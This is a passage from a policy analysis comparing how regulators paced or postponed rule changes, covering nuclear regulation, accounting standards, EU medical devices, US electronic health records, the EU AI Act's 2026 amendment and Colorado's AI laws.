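The NRC is now changing its rules faster than it did after either accident, mostly to reduce requirements. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, calls for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations and guidance. It gave the NRC nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them. The revision covers licensing, radiation limits, environmental reviews, security and inspections at the same time. The NRC must decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. The order also calls for strict limits on design changes after construction begins, which extends the idea behind the backfitting rule.

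The order requires an overhaul on fixed dates. It sets the same deadline for rules and guidance, as the cumulative-effects process would, but a question about overlapping duties is hard to answer when most of the other rules are still drafts. Companies and citizens' groups have to comment on many proposals in the same few months, and groups with few staff will find this hardest.

Nobody has measured the effect on safety yet. Rules finished on the last day of the schedule, 23 November 2026, were less than two weeks old in early December. Serious accidents are also so rare that years without one would prove little. Missed inspections, repeated corrections to the new rules and growing backlogs would show problems sooner.

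Companies may find the change easier to absorb than the one after Three Mile Island, because an operator can often keep its old procedures when a rule becomes less strict. NRC inspectors and licence reviewers, however, have to learn the new rules while still applying the old ones to existing licences, and the order directs the agency to cut staff during the same period.

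## Quiet periods, stages and postponements in other industries

The NRC only started asking how much work its rules created after they had piled up. Other regulators have tried to pace change by announcing a pause in advance, dividing a programme into stages or postponing deadlines that companies couldn't meet.

### Four quiet years in accounting

In July 2006 the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose accounting standards companies use in Europe and many other countries, promised that no major new standard would become compulsory before 1 January 2009. Listed companies in the EU had switched to its standards in 2005, so they would get four years under the same basic rules. The board also planned to leave at least a year between publishing any major standard and making it compulsory. According to IASB (2006), many countries needed that time to translate new standards and,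 where the standards were legally binding, to write them into national law. The board had also faced criticism of its procedures and lobbying for more stability, according to Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *IASB holds off new standards until 2009*.

IAS Plus' *Technical Plan*, a set of notes on the board's June 2006 meeting, records that some companies objected to distant effective dates. When companies may adopt a standard early but needn't for years, their accounts are hard to compare in the meantime. Others were struggling to meet the existing dates, in some cases because the translation wasn't finished.

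The promise limited only when standards took effect. The board could keep publishing them, companies could adopt a new standard early, and interpretations and minor amendments were exempt. The board also gave up little by pausing, because it was rewriting many standards jointly with its American counterpart and already considered it impractical to finish many of them by 2008.

The board kept its promise during the financial crisis, but only in a literal sense. In October 2008, under pressure from European governments, it let banks move some assets out of the category that they had to value at current market prices, and backdate the change to July. Banks could choose whether to use the new option, so the board hadn't imposed a major standard early. But this was the most contentious rule change of the quiet period, and it got the least scrutiny because the board skipped its usual public consultation.

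The pause also bunched changes together. The board had agreed in June 2006 that most of the standards due in 2007 would take effect on 1 January 2009, and several did, including revised rules on how companies present their accounts and report on their separate lines of business. By June 2010 the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2010) expected another "big bang" around 2012 or 2013 unless the board staggered the dates, and the board planned to ask companies which they preferred. The board did stagger them, with one group taking effect in 2013 and the big standards on financial instruments, revenue and leases following in 2018 and 2019. The quiet years were meant to help companies apply the older standards better, but these dates don't show whether they did.

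### Medical devices in the EU

In 2017, EU legislators adopted Regulation 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation, to replace older directives on devices such as pacemakers and infusion pumps. Manufacturers of most higher-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, and the new law required stronger evidence to get one. Notified bodies also had to apply for permission to work under the new law. The first received it in January 2019, only 16 months before the rules were due to apply.

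| Decision | Effect on dates |
|---|---|
| May 2017: regulation published | Applies from 26 May 2020; old certificates last until May 2024 at the latest |
| April 2020: delay because of COVID-19 | Applies from 26 May 2021 |
| January 2022: extension for laboratory tests, under a sister regulation | Deadlines between 2025 and 2028, the earliest for high-risk tests |
| March 2023: Regulation 2023/607 | Old certificates can last until December 2027 for higher-risk devices and December 2028 for others |
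| 2024: second extension for laboratory tests | Deadlines between December 2027 and December 2029 |
| December 2025: Commission proposes a wider revision | Still in progress |

RAPath's *Transitional provisions & timelines*, an unofficial guide for manufacturers, lists the original and revised application dates. It attributes the repeated extensions to a shortage of notified bodies and the large number of devices they had to recertify.

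By January 2023 only 36 notified bodies had permission to certify devices under the new law. According to Commission figures from October 2022, 22,793 certificates were valid under the old directives, and 17,095 of them would expire in the first five months of 2024. Manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications for new certificates, and notified bodies had issued 1,990. Old and new certificates don't correspond one to one, but the gap was too large for that to matter much. According to the preamble to the 2023 regulation, which EU Monitor reproduces, many manufacturers, especially smaller firms, also weren't ready to show that they met the new requirements.

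The extension changed the dates but not the requirements, as EUbusiness explains. It also abolished the "sell-off" date, after which shops and distributors would have had to stop selling devices made under old certificates. To qualify, manufacturers had to apply to a notified body by May 2024, have a signed agreement with one by that September, and make no significant changes to the device.

Old devices could therefore stay on the market. ACRP's *EU Adopts New Approach to Medical Device Regulation Deadlines* (2023), from an association of clinical research professionals, points out that the extension did nothing for new or significantly changed devices. It also didn't help products that sell in small numbers if certification costs more than they earn, because an extension only postpones the decision to withdraw them. Paediatric cardiologists, for example, had warned that manufacturers were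 dropping catheters for children with heart defects.

Firms that prepared on time were worse off in some ways. Suppose one maker of infusion pumps gets its new certificate in June 2021, while another keeps selling under an old one. New certificates last for at most five years, so the prepared company has to renew by June 2026, while its competitor has until December 2028 to get its first new certificate. If certification costs €500,000 and the cost of capital is 5% a year, paying seven and a half years later saves the competitor about €150,000 in 2021 terms, and it also avoids a renewal. The prepared company gains the freedom to improve its pump, which matters most for devices that change often, such as those with AI built in. The American utilities that built their emergency centres promptly after Three Mile Island got no such benefit, and then had to reinforce the centres.

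The postponements may do more harm by making the next deadline less credible. A manufacturer that has seen lawmakers move the dates several times has good reason to expect another delay. If enough manufacturers wait, the notified bodies will face another rush in 2027 and 2028, and lawmakers will have to choose between another extension and shortages. This prediction is based on manufacturers' incentives rather than data on what they have done. The 2024 application deadline was a sensible precaution against such a rush, since companies that wanted to wait now had to join the queue first. ACRP still advised companies to move to the new rules as soon as they could.

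The Commission's 2025 proposal would go further than the extensions and change the rules themselves, for example by dropping the five-year limit on certificates. That would make certification cheaper over a device's lifetime, but companies that had just paid for a renewal would again have been better off waiting.

### Electronic health records in the United States

The best case for moving quickly comes from American hospitals. In February 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to replace paper files with electronic health records. To get the money, they had to show "meaningful use" of a certified system. Two agencies wrote the requirements: the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the big public health insurance programmes, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets technical standards.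 Payments began in 2011, and in 2015 CMS began cutting Medicare payments to those who didn't comply.

| Stage | Main purpose | Final rule | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record patients' data electronically | July 2010 | 2011 |
| 2 | Share data with patients and other providers | September 2012 | 2014 |
| 3 | Use the data to improve care | October 2015 | Optional in 2017, compulsory in 2018 |

Each hospital moved through the stages on a schedule that depended on when it joined. GAO's *Electronic Health Record Programs* (2014) shows that a hospital that joined in 2011 stayed in Stage 1 for three years, while one that joined in 2013 stayed for two. Late starters therefore didn't have to begin with the hardest requirements. The early thresholds were also low. Stage 1 hospitals had to enter orders by computer for 30% of patients, and in 2011 and 2012 they reported doing so for more than 84%.

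Hospitals adopted the systems fast. Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and Ashish Jha of Harvard compared 4,268 hospitals that could get the payments with 851 that couldn't, from 2008 to 2015. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year afterwards (University of Michigan, *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*, 2017). Among ineligible hospitals, yearly growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives an effect of about 8 points a year for the programme.

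This method, called difference in differences, assumes that both groups would have sped up equally without the money. That is questionable here, because the eligible hospitals were already moving faster. Many were also closer to having a basic system than the usual figures suggest. Officials often cited a baseline of 9% of hospitals with a basic system in 2008. Everson, Rubin and Friedman (2020), in *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH*, re-examined the survey behind that figure and found that a hospital counted only if it had all ten functions on a list. The median hospital already had six, and 73% of hospitals said they had at least partly installed an electronic record. A hospital with nine functions that added the tenth after 2011 could therefore be counted as a new adopter.

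Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, found a smaller effect. Adoption among independent hospitals rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. Without the payments, they estimate, it would have reached 67% in 2011 and 77% by 2013. The payments therefore brought adoption forward by two years, at $48 million for each additional hospital that adopted a system, because most of the money went to hospitals that would have bought one anyway. The estimate stops in 2011, before Stage 2 and the penalties, so it doesn't show whether the later stages added anything. Neither study can separate the effect of the stages from the effect of the money, since no hospitals got the payments without the stages. Congress provided up to $27 billion, which regulators of AI companies are unlikely to have.

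Even so, the gains lasted. Average adoption across all the functions that *Pre-pandemic assessment* tracked rose from 36% in 2009 to 91% in 2019.

### Stage 2 and the early start on Stage 3

Stage 2 was much harder. In late 2013, months before many hospitals needed to comply, 59% had a basic EHR system but only 5.8% could meet every Stage 2 requirement, according to *More Than Half of U.S. Hospitals Have at Least a Basic EHR*. Most were close, with 60% already able to meet at least 13 of the 16 core objectives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Hospitals Struggle With View, Download and Especially Transmit, Survey Finds* (2014). Hospitals struggled with requirements such as letting patients view, download and send their own records, which only 10% could do. By 1 August 2014, only 78 hospitals had formally reported that they met Stage 2, according to Healthcare IT News' *Despite uptick,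 MU numbers underwhelm*.

Then hospitals caught up quickly. By the end of 2014 about 40% could meet all 16 core objectives, up from 6% a year earlier, according to AHA (2015), the news service of the American Hospital Association. This is strong evidence that a regulator doesn't have to wait until organisations are ready. A hospital that can meet 13 of the 16 objectives may leave the rest for years unless it faces a deadline and a penalty.

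The critics' main complaint was that officials planned each stage before they knew how the last one had gone. Slight, Berner and colleagues (2015), in *Meaningful Use of Electronic Health Records*, note that the government's advisory committee submitted its first recommendations for Stage 3 in early 2013, a year before any hospital started Stage 2. The agencies partly accepted this criticism. In December 2013 they proposed extending Stage 2 through 2016 and starting Stage 3 in 2017, so that they could use data from Stage 2 to design Stage 3 (ONC, *Progress on Adoption of Electronic Health Records*).

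That left less time for learning than it appears to. CMS published its Stage 3 proposal on 30 March 2015, when most hospitals had spent a year or less in Stage 2. Two weeks later it proposed changes to Stage 2. It adopted both in one final rule that October, after reviewing the results that providers had reported for Stages 1 and 2 and holding listening sessions, according to the Federal Register (2015). One change required a provider to get only one patient to use online access to records, instead of 5% of patients. Meanwhile, more than 60% of hospitals and about 90% of physicians had yet to report meeting Stage 2, according to the AHA (2015), and the association's president called Stage 3 "too much too soon". Hospitals have an interest in easier rules, and some providers weren't due to start Stage 2 yet. But CMS later eased Stage 3 as well, and in 2018 it replaced the hospitals' stages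 with a points system.

A longer gap between stages might not have told officials much more about whether Stage 1 had helped patients. GAO found that the agencies measured how many providers took part but not whether care became better, safer or cheaper. Officials also learned little about how the software worked once hospitals had installed it. They certified products before installation, and *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* describes the programme's later checks as "never effective".

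The stages also overlapped with other changes. Halamka and Tripathi (2017), in *The HITECH Era in Retrospect*, credit the programme with something close to a miracle but think it lost the support of doctors. Doctors had to learn new billing codes, privacy rules and payment models at the same time, and fit it all into 12-minute visits. Software companies had their developers work on certification instead of making their products easier to use. Some providers met the requirement to send secure email by setting up mailboxes that nobody read.

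Slight and colleagues, who gathered the views of 35 specialists, give more specific examples. The University of Washington postponed tools it had been building to detect sepsis early and to spot patients who were getting worse, and moved the programmers to meaningful use. Kaiser Permanente, a large health system that runs its own pharmacies and clinics, spent heavily on sending summaries to outside providers, which affected less than 2% of its patients. Most of the specialists came from large or academic institutions, which were more likely than a small rural hospital to have such projects to postpone. Intermountain Healthcare, a system of 22 hospitals, expected to profit from Stage 1, with $46.3 million in payments against $17.3 million in costs.

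Kerry Young reported in a health policy newsletter that consumer advocates and employers criticised CMS for delaying Stage 2, while hospitals complained about the pace. The advocates and employers had a case, because patients moving between hospitals needed their records to follow them, and data sharing was the purpose of the later stages. Halamka and Tripathi reply that CMS demanded sharing before anybody had built what it depends on, such as a way to match patients across hospitals or a national directory of doctors' electronic addresses.

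### What regulators knew when they set the next date

The regulators who knew most about readiness did not set the slowest timetable.

| Date that regulators or legislators set | When they set it | What they knew about readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, new accounting standards | July 2006 | Complaints about translation and lead times; many of the board's own projects would run late |
| 2020, medical devices | 2017 | No notified body yet had permission to work under the new law |
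| 2027 and 2028, medical devices | March 2023 | Number of notified bodies, applications and expiring certificates |
| 2014, health records Stage 2 | September 2012 | About 45% of hospitals had taken part in the first year |
| 2018, health records Stage 3 | October 2015 | Most hospitals had not yet reported meeting Stage 2 |

The accounting board had hardly any data, but it needed little because it was choosing a date late enough to suit almost everyone. EU legislators set the original date for devices without knowing whether the certifiers would exist, and by 2023, given the figures, they had little choice but to postpone it. The American health agencies had the best information, including yearly surveys of hospitals and reports from every provider they paid, and they went ahead when the numbers were low.

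For Stage 2 that was partly justified, because organisations can be unready for different reasons. A hospital that lacks a function can buy software and train its staff, and a deadline gives it a reason to start. But a device manufacturer that has finished its paperwork can't fix a shortage of notified bodies, and a hospital can't send records to a clinic whose system won't accept them. An earlier deadline only leaves more organisations waiting. So before setting a date, a regulator needs to know how many organisations are unready and whether they are waiting for others.

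The EU could have used a readiness trigger for devices in 2017, for instance by starting the transition period only once a certain number of notified bodies were authorised. That would have spared manufacturers that prepared on time some of the deadline changes. But it would also have let national authorities, which decide on the notified bodies' applications, delay the whole law by working slowly.

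## AI laws rewritten before they applied: the European Union and Colorado

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a readiness trigger for the AI Act's high-risk rules, which would tie their start to the readiness of the standards companies needed to follow them. A similar trigger might have helped with medical devices. The rules were due to start in less than nine months, and the standards weren't finished. The European Parliament and the member states accepted a delay but preferred fixed dates. Colorado, which had passed a similar law a few weeks before the EU did, postponed it once and then replaced it in May 2026, also before it had applied.

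### The timetable of 2024

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in steps. Bans on a few harmful practices applied from 2 February 2025, together with a duty on companies to ensure their staff understood the AI systems they worked with. The rules for general-purpose models followed that August. Most of the remaining rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, including the high-risk rules for systems on the Act's own list, which covers areas such as hiring, education, policing and border control. The high-risk rules for AI built into products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices, were due to apply on 2 August 2027.

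The high-risk rules are deliberately broad. For example, a system's accuracy must be "appropriate" and any remaining risks must be acceptable. The Centre for European Reform's *Implementing the AI Act*, an early think-tank assessment, supported this approach because companies would have to do better as the technology improved. But a company selling software that ranks job applicants can't show that the software's accuracy is appropriate until somebody decides how to measure it, which the harmonised standards were meant to do.

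The Commission asked the European standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025, which would have given companies sixteen months to apply them. The Centre for European Reform thought this date unrealistic, because standards bodies have to consult many participants and AI was changing quickly. The standards bodies missed the deadline, and in October 2025 the two in charge, CEN and CENELEC, announced measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026, several months after companies were supposed to comply. National governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules and in approving notified bodies.

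### The readiness trigger and the fixed dates

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November 2025, became known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the rules for listed systems would have applied six months after the Commission decided that companies had enough help to comply, and the rules for products twelve months after. This help could be harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself) or the Commission's own guidelines. If the Commission decided late or not at all, the rules would still have applied from 2 December 2027 for listed systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

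The trigger could only make the rules apply earlier than these final dates. If the Commission had made its decision on 1 March 2027, the rules for listed systems would have applied from 1 September 2027, three months before their final date, and those for products from 1 March 2028, five months before theirs. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to listed systems, and one after 2 August 2027 would have made no difference to either group. Even if the standards had still been missing at the end of 2027, the rules would have applied on the final dates.

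It also had a flaw that a trigger for devices would have shared, because the body deciding whether the support was ready would have been partly responsible for producing it. The Commission could have met the condition by publishing guidelines and declaring them adequate.

Member states objected mainly to the uncertainty. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland called fixed, predictable extensions essential for legal certainty. Denmark also wanted definitive deadlines, but noted that the draft postponed the Commission's guidance along with the rules. It proposed giving companies the guidance at least six months before they had to comply. The European Parliament also cited legal certainty as a reason for fixed dates in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release on the position it adopted on 26 March 2026.

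Legislators then simply turned the Commission's final dates into the application dates.

| Duty | AI Act, 2024 | Commission, November 2025 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules, listed systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules, products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
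| Marking AI-generated content, systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on sexual images made without consent | None | None | Proposed | 2 December 2026 |

The fixed dates were a reasonable choice. They let every company know when to be ready. They also gave up at most a few months of earlier protection, since the Commission was unlikely to declare everything ready long before mid-2027. Six months' notice would also have been short. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) warns that risk management, technical documentation and outside assessments take considerable time to set up.

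But with fixed dates, if the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between another extension and rules that companies can't easily follow, as EU legislators did with medical devices in 2023. American nuclear regulators partly address this problem by having NRC staff ask for more time for a rule whenever the guidance for it is late. The preamble to the final EU law calls for the European Commission to have its support measures ready "in due time" but includes no provision for delays.

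### Eight months of negotiation

The Commission carried out no impact assessment for the proposal because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. The claim about options is hard to accept, at least for the timetable, because Parliament and the member states compared two options within a few months and chose the one the Commission hadn't proposed. The Commission did receive 513 responses to a call for evidence in the autumn of 2025, and it estimated the savings from the whole package at about €297 million to €433 million.

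The negotiators were under pressure from the deadline they wanted to move, 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the member states agreed on a negotiating position on 13 March, and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the two sides had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed about the AI Act's list of product safety laws. They reached an agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

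The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline it moved. Companies had known about the political deal since May, so probably few were surprised. Companies that had stopped preparing in November turned out to be right, but careful ones had to prepare for two different dates from November to May, and the old date remained the law until the last week of July.

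The package also grew along the way. This largely fits Callander and Martin's model, in which each repair comes with concessions on substance. Nearly everyone wanted the postponement adopted before August, so anyone with another request had some leverage. Spain asked the Council for a new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Finland warned that new bans would complicate the negotiations and push adoption closer to August. Belgium supported the aim of the ban but didn't want it to hold up the rest. Both worries were justified, though the product safety list, rather than the ban, caused the delay in April.

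Support in Parliament had weakened by the final vote. The European Parliament's *AI Act* records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, up from 23 abstentions in March. The number of opponents barely changed, so many members probably accepted the delay but disliked something else in the deal.

### What else the amendment changed

Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, as planned. Since then, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Generative systems that go on sale after that date must mark their output in a machine-readable way from the start, while systems already on sale got four extra months. This timing roughly matched the advice of the EU's data protection authorities. According to Pingen's summary of their joint opinion of January 2026, they expressed concern that postponing the high-risk rules could affect people's fundamental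 rights, and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for duties such as transparency.

The new ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems, often called nudifier apps, that create realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell a system made to create such material, or a general image generator that can foreseeably be made to produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training to refuse requests. Users break the ban only if they use a system to create such material.

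Legislators gave companies just over four months after publication to comply with the ban. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports that the member states had wanted it to start around February 2027. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original AI Act, objected that this would allow almost a year of harm. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, worried that providers couldn't tell which safeguards would be good enough and that checking for consent could itself threaten privacy. The final text ties safeguards to the state of the art, which should keep the rule up to date but means companies will have to work out what it requires each year.

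Legislators accepted overlap in this case, so companies had to build safeguards to comply with the new ban while they were still adapting to the transparency rules that began in August. The harm was visible and growing, and companies can block the banned images without waiting for a standards body or a notified body, whereas the high-risk rules depend on both.

The amendment also changed a duty that had applied since February 2025, which required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The Commission wanted to remove this duty and ask governments to encourage training instead. Estonia objected that AI skills matter in every job and suggested that governments should help companies with the duty. Under the compromise, companies must still support their staff's learning but don't have to guarantee any particular level. A company that trained its staff in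 2025 can continue as before, so the change wasted little of that effort. This is also one of the few amendments for which legislators could draw on experience with the existing rule.

Manufacturers face more uncertainty. The amendment narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient will no longer count as high-risk unless its failure could hurt someone. It also moves machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

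Some industries had wanted the same treatment for toys, medical devices and other products. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, warned that moving AI rules into separate product laws could delay the standards for those products. Caroli gave the example of a doll with a chatbot that tells a child to do something dangerous. Nobody might be responsible until the toy safety law was updated. The final law leaves toys and medical devices under the AI Act, but the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which duties it can relax for products that other laws already regulate with equal protection. Manufacturers therefore don't yet know exactly which rules they will have to follow in August 2028.

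Another change moves work from national authorities to the AI Office, which now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company group made both, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions such as systems used by police and banks. This relieves national authorities, which were the weaker part of the arrangement, but concentrates the work in one office. The European Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks under its own version of the plan, and that it could fill only 15 of those positions by moving people from other work.

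### Systems that reach the market before the deadline

Article 111 of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their makers significantly change the design afterwards. The 2024 law set the cut-off at 2 August 2026 for both listed systems and products. The amendment replaces that date with the new application dates, so the exemption now also covers listed systems put on the market in the following sixteen months and products put on the market in the following twenty-four.

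According to the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, the exemption lets a company that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline keep selling units of the same type and model without any extra certification, as long as the design stays the same.

Caroli gave the example of hiring software, which may stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely if a vendor puts it on the market before 2 December 2027. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the clause a loophole and said it gives companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems early, because those have the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected that a large share of the high-risk systems sold before the deadline would never have to comply.

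In its proposal, the Commission had defended the amendments by arguing that missing standards and authorities would make compliance much more expensive without good reason, and that the grace period only needed clarifying. It did not expect the amendments to change the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights, because they altered neither the range of systems covered nor the requirements. This last argument is weak, because when a law exempts everything sold before it applies, postponing its application changes which systems it covers. A hiring system launched in January 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but under the new one it may never have to.

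Vranken's forecast that many systems will stay exempt permanently is less certain, because it depends on how long AI products go without a significant change. Vendors often build hiring chatbots on general-purpose models, which developers replace several times a year. If switching to a new model counts as a significant change, the exemption for those chatbots will be short. A bank's credit-scoring formula may stay the same for ten years and could remain exempt throughout. The Commission planned guidelines on a related concept, "substantial modification", but nobody has yet tested in court what counts as a significant change.

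The exemption may do more harm by discouraging improvements. Suppose a vendor discovers in 2029 that its exempt hiring software ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Retraining the system might count as a significant change and bring in all the high-risk duties at once, whereas a cheap adjustment to the scores might not, so the vendor has a reason to choose the adjustment. Makers of medical devices had a similar reason to leave their old products alone, since a significant change ended the extra time on their old certificates. European rules on discrimination and data protection limit the damage because they still apply to the exempt system, as do the AI Act's own bans.

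So far, the only evidence for a rush to market is an argument about incentives, since the deadline is a year away. Vranken and Lagodinsky both opposed the package, but their argument doesn't depend on their motives.

Legislators could have avoided most of the problem by postponing the duties to December 2027 but exempting only systems sold before August 2026. Vendors launching a system in 2027 would then have known that they had to comply by the end of that year. The same regulation takes this approach to marking AI-generated content, giving extra time only to systems sold before 2 August 2026. The amendment also keeps 2 August 2030 as the date by which all high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply. Because the duties now start later but this deadline is unchanged, the longest possible grace period for a listed system fell from four years to two years and eight months. Systems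 meant for private employers and banks have no final date.

### Where the preparations stand

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the package from the opposite side, arguing that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so Brussels only bought itself time. Lewis Silkin's description of the result supports part of this, since the main obligations, such as risk management and documentation, have not changed. But the changes are more than cosmetic for makers of machinery, or of products whose AI is only a convenience.

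Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how standards bodies and governments use it. If CEN and CENELEC meet their target of finishing the main standards by the end of 2026, companies with listed systems will have about eleven months to apply them, less than the sixteen months in the original plan. In practice they will have less time, because a standard gives companies a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has accepted it and published a reference to it in the Official Journal. In March 2026 the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* still said that key standards might not be finished by August, and the July regulation cited their lateness as a reason for the delay.

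National authorities weren't ready either. Governments were due to name them by August 2025, but by March 2026 most hadn't told the Commission who their single point of contact was. According to Ireland's comments, Germany suggested extending that deadline, or at least having the Commission wait before taking late governments to court. The final regulation doesn't change the deadline, so any government that still hasn't acted is now sixteen months late. However, it gives governments an extra year, until August 2027, to open at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies can test new systems.

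To prevent a shortage of assessors like the one for medical devices, the amendment lets notified bodies that already certify products under other safety laws assess the AI in those products too. They must apply for full approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and they can often use one application for both laws. The arrangement is sensible, but the text is unclear about how long it lasts. The preamble describes an 18-month power, which would end six months before the product rules apply, but the article sets only the deadline for applications.

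Several other texts that companies need will also arrive late in the day.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product safety laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission decisions on which duties to relax for products |
| 2 September 2027 | Guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to listed systems |
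| 28 January 2028 | Notified bodies from other sectors must have applied for approval |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to products; equivalent rules apply to machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply |

The monitoring template is due only three months before vendors of listed systems must comply, half the notice that Denmark asked for. In November 2025 the Commission was also preparing about a dozen sets of guidelines, on topics from incident reporting to responsibilities along the supply chain. The amendment adds to the standards bodies' work, because the Commission must now ask them for standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together. Companies will therefore spend the extra sixteen months adapting to one set of changes while they wait for the next.

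### Colorado's two laws

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It covered AI systems that make, or play a substantial part in, important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. Developers and the companies using their systems would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The companies using the systems would also need a risk management programme, regular impact assessments and a way for people to appeal against decisions. Polis had reservations about the law and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

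Colorado set out the duties early and left more than twenty months to revise them before they applied. This looked cautious, but companies had good reason not to prepare much, because the governor had told them on the first day that the text would probably change.

Colorado legislators tried and failed to amend the law in the spring of 2025. In a special session that August, they changed only its effective date, from February to the end of June 2026, and left its problems unresolved. A December 2025 presidential executive order on state AI laws singled out Colorado's for criticism. The law also faced a court challenge, which gave companies another reason to wait.

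In May 2026, a month or two before the new deadline, the legislature passed Senate Bill 26-189 in under two weeks. The bill repealed the first law and replaced its categories with new ones, which apply from 1 January 2027, so it counts as an overhaul by the definitions used here. Coloradans had been arguing about the first law for two years, but companies and consumer groups had little time to read the new text and find mistakes in it. Correcting those mistakes after January would mean yet another change.

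Nobody seems to have measured how much compliance work the repeal wasted. A company's list of the AI systems it uses to choose tenants or employees should remain useful, because the company will need it under almost any law on the subject. Impact assessments and contracts written around the old definitions are more likely to need replacing.

Suppose a company spent 100 hours listing its AI systems and 200 hours classifying and assessing them under Colorado's first law. If it can reuse only the list, it has lost two thirds of its work, while a competitor that did nothing has lost none. A company that did the same work for the EU's high-risk rules would keep nearly all of it, unless it makes machinery or its product no longer counts as high-risk.

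If most companies in Colorado waited to prepare, the repeal wasted little work. But the two years of notice would also have done little good, because those companies would have been no readier in June 2026 than when Polis signed the law.

### Postponing a rule and replacing it

| | EU, listed systems | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Law adopted | June 2024 | May 2024 |
| Original start | 2 August 2026 | February 2026 |
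| Date changes before the rewrite | None | One, to June 2026 |
| Time left when the rewrite came | 6 days | One to two months |
| Basic categories | Kept, with a narrower definition for some products | Replaced |
| Next start | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Notice of the new rules | 16 months | Less than 8 months |

The EU's approach made better use of work companies had already done and gave them more notice, though they need much of that time for standards that don't exist yet. Colorado's approach could fix a fault in the basic design, which a postponement can't. If Raposo is right that the AI Act asks for too much, the EU has kept the fault and will face the same argument in 2027, after companies have spent more on complying. But if the basic design is sound, Colorado discarded two years of preparation in favor of a text it may also have to correct.

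As with medical devices, both decisions made the next deadline less believable, and companies that waited did better than those that prepared. Legislators could offset this by rewarding early compliance, for instance with lighter inspections or by letting certificates issued early expire no sooner than those issued later. Neither the EU's amendment nor the extension of medical device certificates offers companies much reward for complying early.

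Neither case shows whether the original rules would have worked. No company ever had to carry out an impact assessment under Colorado's first law, and no vendor has had to meet the EU's high-risk requirements. Legislators in both places therefore based their revisions of the core duties on forecasts, most of them from people who expected to pay for compliance. They learned about readiness by counting missing standards and authorities that had not been named, but they learned nothing about whether the duties reduce discrimination or catch faulty systems. In the terms of the investment models, the delay had little of the value of waiting for information, because the most useful information comes only from a rule in use.

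EU legislators could learn something from Colorado's second law. If it takes effect on time, they will have eleven months to observe it before the EU's own rules apply to hiring and credit systems. Judging by the GDPR, that is long enough to see whether companies rewrite their notices, but too short to see whether companies change how they make decisions.

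## Revising safety frameworks and codes for frontier models

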